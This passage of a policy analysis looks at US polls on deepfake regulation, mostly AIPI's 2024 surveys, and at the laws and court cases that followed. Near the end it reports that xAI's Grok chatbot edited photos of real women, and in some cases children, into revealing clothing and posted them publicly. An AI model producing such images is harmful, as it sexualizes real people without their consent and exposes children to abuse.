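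Support has also lasted. When the university repeated the question between 30 July and 7 August 2025, this time with 1,202 adults rather than registered voters, 80% were in favour, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But more people found the counterarguments convincing. The argument that defamation law already covers the problem was convincing to 53%, up from 44%. The argument that campaigns can put deepfakes to good use, such as showing what a new hospital would look like, was convincing to 56%, up from 45%.

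Neither counterargument included the danger that officials might use such a law to suppress criticism. Morning Consult polled 2,005 registered voters from 13 to 15 May 2025 for the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), which campaigns for free speech, and 81% were concerned that officials would abuse rules on election-related AI content in this way. FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025) reported that when the same voters had to choose, 47% thought it more important to protect free speech in politics, even if some deceptive content got through, and 37% thought it more important to stop deceptive content.

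FIRE is an advocacy group too, and the wording of its question favored its own position. The option of stopping deception included a warning that this would limit speech "that would otherwise be protected by the First Amendment", according to FIRE's *Americans worry about AI in politics*. FIRE also wrote in its headline that voters "strongly support" putting free speech first, although fewer than half had chosen that option.

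The FIRE and Maryland results are compatible, because a voter can value free speech above stopping deception in general and still want to ban fake campaign advertisements. In FIRE's own poll, 60% thought sharing AI-generated content did more harm to elections than government regulation of it, and two-thirds thought it unacceptable to use AI to make a realistic advertisement showing a candidate at an event they never attended. Support for a specific ban is therefore fairly solid, but AIPI's 75% is weak evidence of how voters would react if opponents persuaded them that the ban threatened free speech.

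### Developer liability and the SB 1047 polls

AIPI wants regulation and wrote its own questions, so readers can reasonably suspect that it chose wording to suit its cause. On banning deepfakes, other pollsters got similar results, which is good evidence against that suspicion. There is no such check on the developer liability results, because the other deepfake polls had no question about whether a company should pay for what users make with its model. Data for Progress asked about suing the person who made the deepfake, and YouGov asked about platforms that fail to remove one. Creators and platforms are both easier to blame than a company that only supplied the tool.

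The best evidence on AIPI's wording about developers comes from polls on SB 1047, a California bill to set safety requirements for developers of large AI models. After critics objected to earlier polls on the bill, AIPI's Daniel Colson wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September 2024. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the first question in full. The question described the bill and set out both sides' arguments, and 62% of respondents supported the bill while 25% opposed it.

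AIPI's earlier *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), written without Ball, found 59% in favour and 20% against. Support was no lower in the joint poll with Ball, which counts against the suspicion that AIPI's wording had been inflating it. But later in the joint poll, when Colson and Ball named prominent people and groups on each side, only 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics.

A hostile question reversed the result, though neither side had a majority. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports a poll of 1,005 likely voters that the firm Bold Decision ran from 9 to 12 August. Respondents had just read that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs. The next question described SB 1047 as a law that could cost small startups tens of millions of dollars if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and gave no argument in its favour. In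 response, 46% opposed the bill, 28% supported it and 26% were neutral.

Support for SB 1047 was thus 34 points lower in August than in the joint poll a month later. Most voters probably knew little about the bill and relied on what the pollster told them. They may be just as easy to sway on liability for deepfakes. In AIPI's December 2023 poll, 53% would hold the company liable for sexual deepfakes when the alternative was to blame the individuals. That share was 87% in January 2024, when respondents could blame both.

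AIPI's earlier SB 1047 survey comes closest to a balanced question on developer liability. It described a law that would make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions, and it included the concern that this would hit small and open-source developers hardest. Support was 59%, 11 points below the 70% who backed a liability law for political deepfakes in February. The two results are hard to compare because the SB 1047 survey covered only California and its question combined liability with mandatory safety tests. The liability it proposed was also much narrower. Under the law AIPI described in February, a company in ElevenLabs' position could be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

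## How were the polls reported, and did the law follow?

Searches found no news story, newsletter or hearing record from early 2024 that named either AIPI poll, so it is unclear how widely the figures spread. The law has moved towards what voters wanted on some measures and hardly at all on others. By early 2026, publishing a nonconsensual sexual deepfake was a federal crime, and more than half the states had laws on election deepfakes. But a federal judge had struck down California's election deepfake laws, a jury had acquitted the man behind the Biden robocall, and Congress had not made AI companies liable for deepfakes that others make with their models. Votes or rulings later in 2026 may have changed some of this.

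### Coverage of the two polls

The searches covered only part of what the press published between January and March 2024, so some outlet may well have reported the polls. AIPI's media page lists its press releases but no coverage of these two surveys. It is therefore unknown whether any reporter repeated the mistaken "more than 80%" for ElevenLabs or the puzzling 4:1 ratio on pornography.

The January poll was relevant to several articles that did not mention it. Mui (2024), in *The AI trust deficit*, covered the robocall, the Swift images and the pressure to regulate deepfakes in a POLITICO newsletter two days after the poll closed. CJR's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) followed on 1 February. Jones, in *Will the Taylor Swift deepfake inspire Congress to finally act on AI?*, asked about the congressional action that AIPI wanted to influence. AIPI's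 release is undated, so these writers may have finished before it came out.

Even a campaign with nearly the same aims did not quote AIPI's numbers. ControlAI's *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, published on 31 January 2024, called for developer liability and cited "a series of recent polls" from many countries, but gave only British figures, with 86% in favour of banning deepfakes and 5% against.

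The only AIPI poll in Seven Letter's February 2024 slides was the January omnibus, from before either scandal. When Seven Letter added slides on deepfakes in March, it took the results from Data for Progress instead. Data for Progress found that 80% of likely voters were very or somewhat concerned about deepfakes of politicians in the November election, and 83% wanted to require AI developers to label AI content used to influence an election. Both sets of slides give the pollster, the date, the sample size and the wording of the questions. Neither gives a margin of error, and the February slides do not mention that AIPI campaigns for regulation.

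AIPI could get its polls into the press. POLITICO (2023) ran an exclusive on an AIPI survey about military AI in November 2023. Robertson (2024), in *Americans wrap their heads around AI*, reported another AIPI survey, of 1,014 people on 10 March, for the same newsletter. Robertson named AIPI, described the sample as a web panel, gave the 4.9-point margin of error, quoted from several questions and linked to the full results. That is more detail than many poll stories give, although Robertson also did not mention AIPI's campaigning.

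According to Robertson's article, 62% of respondents in March supported the ban on AI voice impersonation that President Biden called for in his State of the Union address. In the February poll, 81% had approved of the FCC's vote on AI voices in robocalls. Support may have been lower in March because almost nobody likes robocalls, whereas a ban on impersonation might also apply to comedians. Attaching Biden's name to the idea may also have put off some Republicans.

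A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on election deepfakes on 16 April, and none of the three senators who gave opening statements cited a survey. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, played the Biden robocall and pointed out that a street magician known for bending spoons had made it. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025).

### Bills that came before the polls

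A law that matches a poll result is not evidence that the poll caused the law. The same scandals could have produced both, and lawmakers were already working on most of these measures before AIPI asked about them.

Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, had introduced a bill against sharing sexual deepfakes in December 2022. It failed that year and again in 2023, and Morelle used the Swift images to promote it, as CJR reported. Ten states already prohibited nonconsensual deepfake pornography or gave victims some legal recourse, according to *Nude Deepfakes Spur Legislators*.

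On 11 January, ten days before the robocall, Lazzaro (2024), in *Lawmakers declare war on deepfakes*, described state legislatures as taking the lead on election deepfakes. Culhane (2024), in *The race to regulate deepfakes, AI before November*, counted 39 state bills on AI in campaigns by 5 February, 21 of them introduced since the robocall. The robocall may well have prompted many of those 21 bills, but AIPI's second poll could not have, because it came a week after the count. At most, AIPI's figures could have helped bills advance once lawmakers had written them, and no evidence has turned up that they did.

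### Punishing people for sexual deepfakes

Three days after the January poll closed, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act. It would let the person shown in a nonconsensual sexual deepfake sue whoever made it and anyone who shared it with reckless disregard, as Jones explained. The Senate passed the bill without objection in July 2024, but the House never voted on it and it lapsed. In January 2026 the Senate passed a new version that would allow damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. To become law, the bill still needed to pass the House and get the president's signature. Congress's online record will show whether it has since done so.

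The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law on 19 May 2025, when President Trump signed it. The House had passed it by 409 votes to 2. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or deepfake intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to publish one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. For a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and the Act exempts images that are a matter of public concern.

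The Act also gave social media platforms and similar sites until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report such images. A platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. A rule like this would have helped against reposts of the Swift images, but one of the most prominent posts was up for only about 17 hours, well under the 48 hours allowed.

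The Act is the closest match between AIPI's polls and later federal law, but only a partial one. In January 2024, 91% of voters wanted to hold people liable for using AI models to *create* deepfake pornography, whereas the new crime is publishing it. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult and keeps it private does not break this law, although some state laws go further. The Act also does not require AI companies to restrict their models, a requirement 86% of voters had supported. Government Technology's *4 in 5 People Want Protection Against AI Deepfakes* reported that experts considered the Act "a drop in the bucket" compared with the wider risks of deepfakes.

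### Banning election deepfakes

Eleven states had laws on election deepfakes by the April 2024 hearing, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar. The number reached 28 in 2025. Most of these laws are weaker than the ban that 75% of voters supported in February 2024, because they allow labeled deepfakes. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, complained to Culhane that disclosure does nothing about the false information itself.

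West preferred Minnesota's 2023 law, which prohibits making or sharing a deepfake of someone without their consent, within 90 days of an election, to hurt a candidate or influence the result. That is close to what AIPI asked about. Mui found that California and Washington, by contrast, covered only false depictions of candidates. Some bills covered images and video but not audio, so they would not have applied to the Biden robocall.

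Bans of this kind also cover content that many people would tolerate. Littau (2025), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, gives the example of Mark Kaye, a conservative radio host who made an AI picture of Donald Trump at a party with his arms around a group of Black women. Kaye posted it to more than a million Facebook followers above an article about Black voters supporting Trump. He said he was a "storyteller", not a photojournalist, and had never claimed the picture was real. Littau writes that such images would violate many of the state laws and bills.

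California's laws became the main test. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement that used a copy of Kamala Harris's voice to ridicule her candidacy. California passed two laws that September. AB 2839 prohibited people from distributing materially deceptive election content and required labels on parody. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label materially deceptive election content. Kohls sued, and federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 within weeks.

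In August 2025 Mendez struck down both laws. AB 2839 violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech far more broadly than the state needed to. AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The first ruling is the bigger obstacle to the ban in AIPI's poll, because Congress could amend Section 230 but cannot override the First Amendment by passing a law.

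A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's deepfake law in January 2025 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether it violates free speech. X brought a separate challenge that April.

Congress has not passed a ban of its own. Klobuchar and the Republican senator Josh Hawley sponsored the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates. It was one of three bills on AI in elections before the Senate Rules Committee in May 2024. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Urges Congress to Reject Misguided AI and Elections Legislation* (2024) argued that the bills would "significantly chill core political speech". The committee approved the bills, but News21, a student journalism project, reported later that year that they had stalled.

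Federal agencies did little more. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, announced on 10 September 2024 that it would not vote on a proposed AI rule before that year's election, according to Fortune (2024). Nine days later it instead issued an interpretation that the existing ban on candidates and their agents fraudulently posing as their opponents applies whatever technology they use, including AI. That ban would not stop an ordinary voter from posting a deepfake.

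### Penalties for the Biden robocall

The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the consultant who ordered the robocall, $6 million in September 2024. Lingo Telecom, which relayed the calls, agreed to pay $1 million to settle a separate case, The Verge reported. Kramer's fine, the largest penalty over the call, was for faking the caller ID and did not rely on the FCC's ruling on AI voices.

New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. He stood trial in June 2025, and the jury acquitted him of all 22. Kramer did not deny ordering the call. The defence argued that the primary was not a real election, because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that Kramer had meant to warn people about AI. The jurors did not have to give reasons, so it is unclear whether either argument persuaded them. The case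 shows that existing state criminal law may not produce a conviction even when a defendant admits to a deepfake aimed at voters.

The League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer and the companies that had distributed the calls. It asked the court to bar them from deceptive communications in future elections, according to News21. ElevenLabs was not a defendant.

### Developer liability

Two-thirds of voters in the February poll would have held ElevenLabs liable, but few lawmakers were working on that kind of liability. Mekela Panditharatne, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Mui in January 2024 that federal bills mostly targeted campaigns and their donors or the people who spread deepfakes. Social media companies and AI developers got "relatively little attention".

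Attention to deepfakes grew, mostly in the form of appeals for regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) reported that more than 850 people, including AI experts and industry officials, signed an open letter in February 2024 asking governments to require developers to prevent misuse of their products. That autumn, House members from both parties called for legal liability for developers, according to *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (Cumming, 2024), a post for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks.

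Supporters of liability wanted different laws. ControlAI's proposal, unlike the law in AIPI's February poll, would let a developer defend itself by showing that it had used reasonable techniques to prevent deepfakes, that users could not easily get around those techniques, and that its training data contained no illegal material. Under the NO FAKES Act, a Senate bill, any person or company that creates or shares an unauthorised digital copy of a person would be liable for at least $5,000 per violation. Blumenthal and Hawley's bill would establish that Section 230 does not protect AI companies. Congress had passed none of these by early 2026.

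Local officials had more success against businesses built around sexual deepfakes. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photographs, and several of the sites went offline. The lawsuit did not settle what the maker of a general-purpose model owes the public when somebody misuses the model.

That question reached the courts because of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the end of 2025, X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing. In the Swift case, people had made the images with one company's tool and spread them on another company's platform. But xAI owned both Grok and X, and Grok itself posted the edited photographs publicly, which makes it much harder to argue that only the user published anything.

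California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January 2026 and demanded two days later that it stop producing and distributing the images. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York the same week over sexual deepfakes Grok had made of her. The company restricted Grok's editing of pictures of real people. The investigation and the lawsuit are still only accusations, and when they began, no American court was known to have held the maker of a general-purpose model liable for a user's deepfake.
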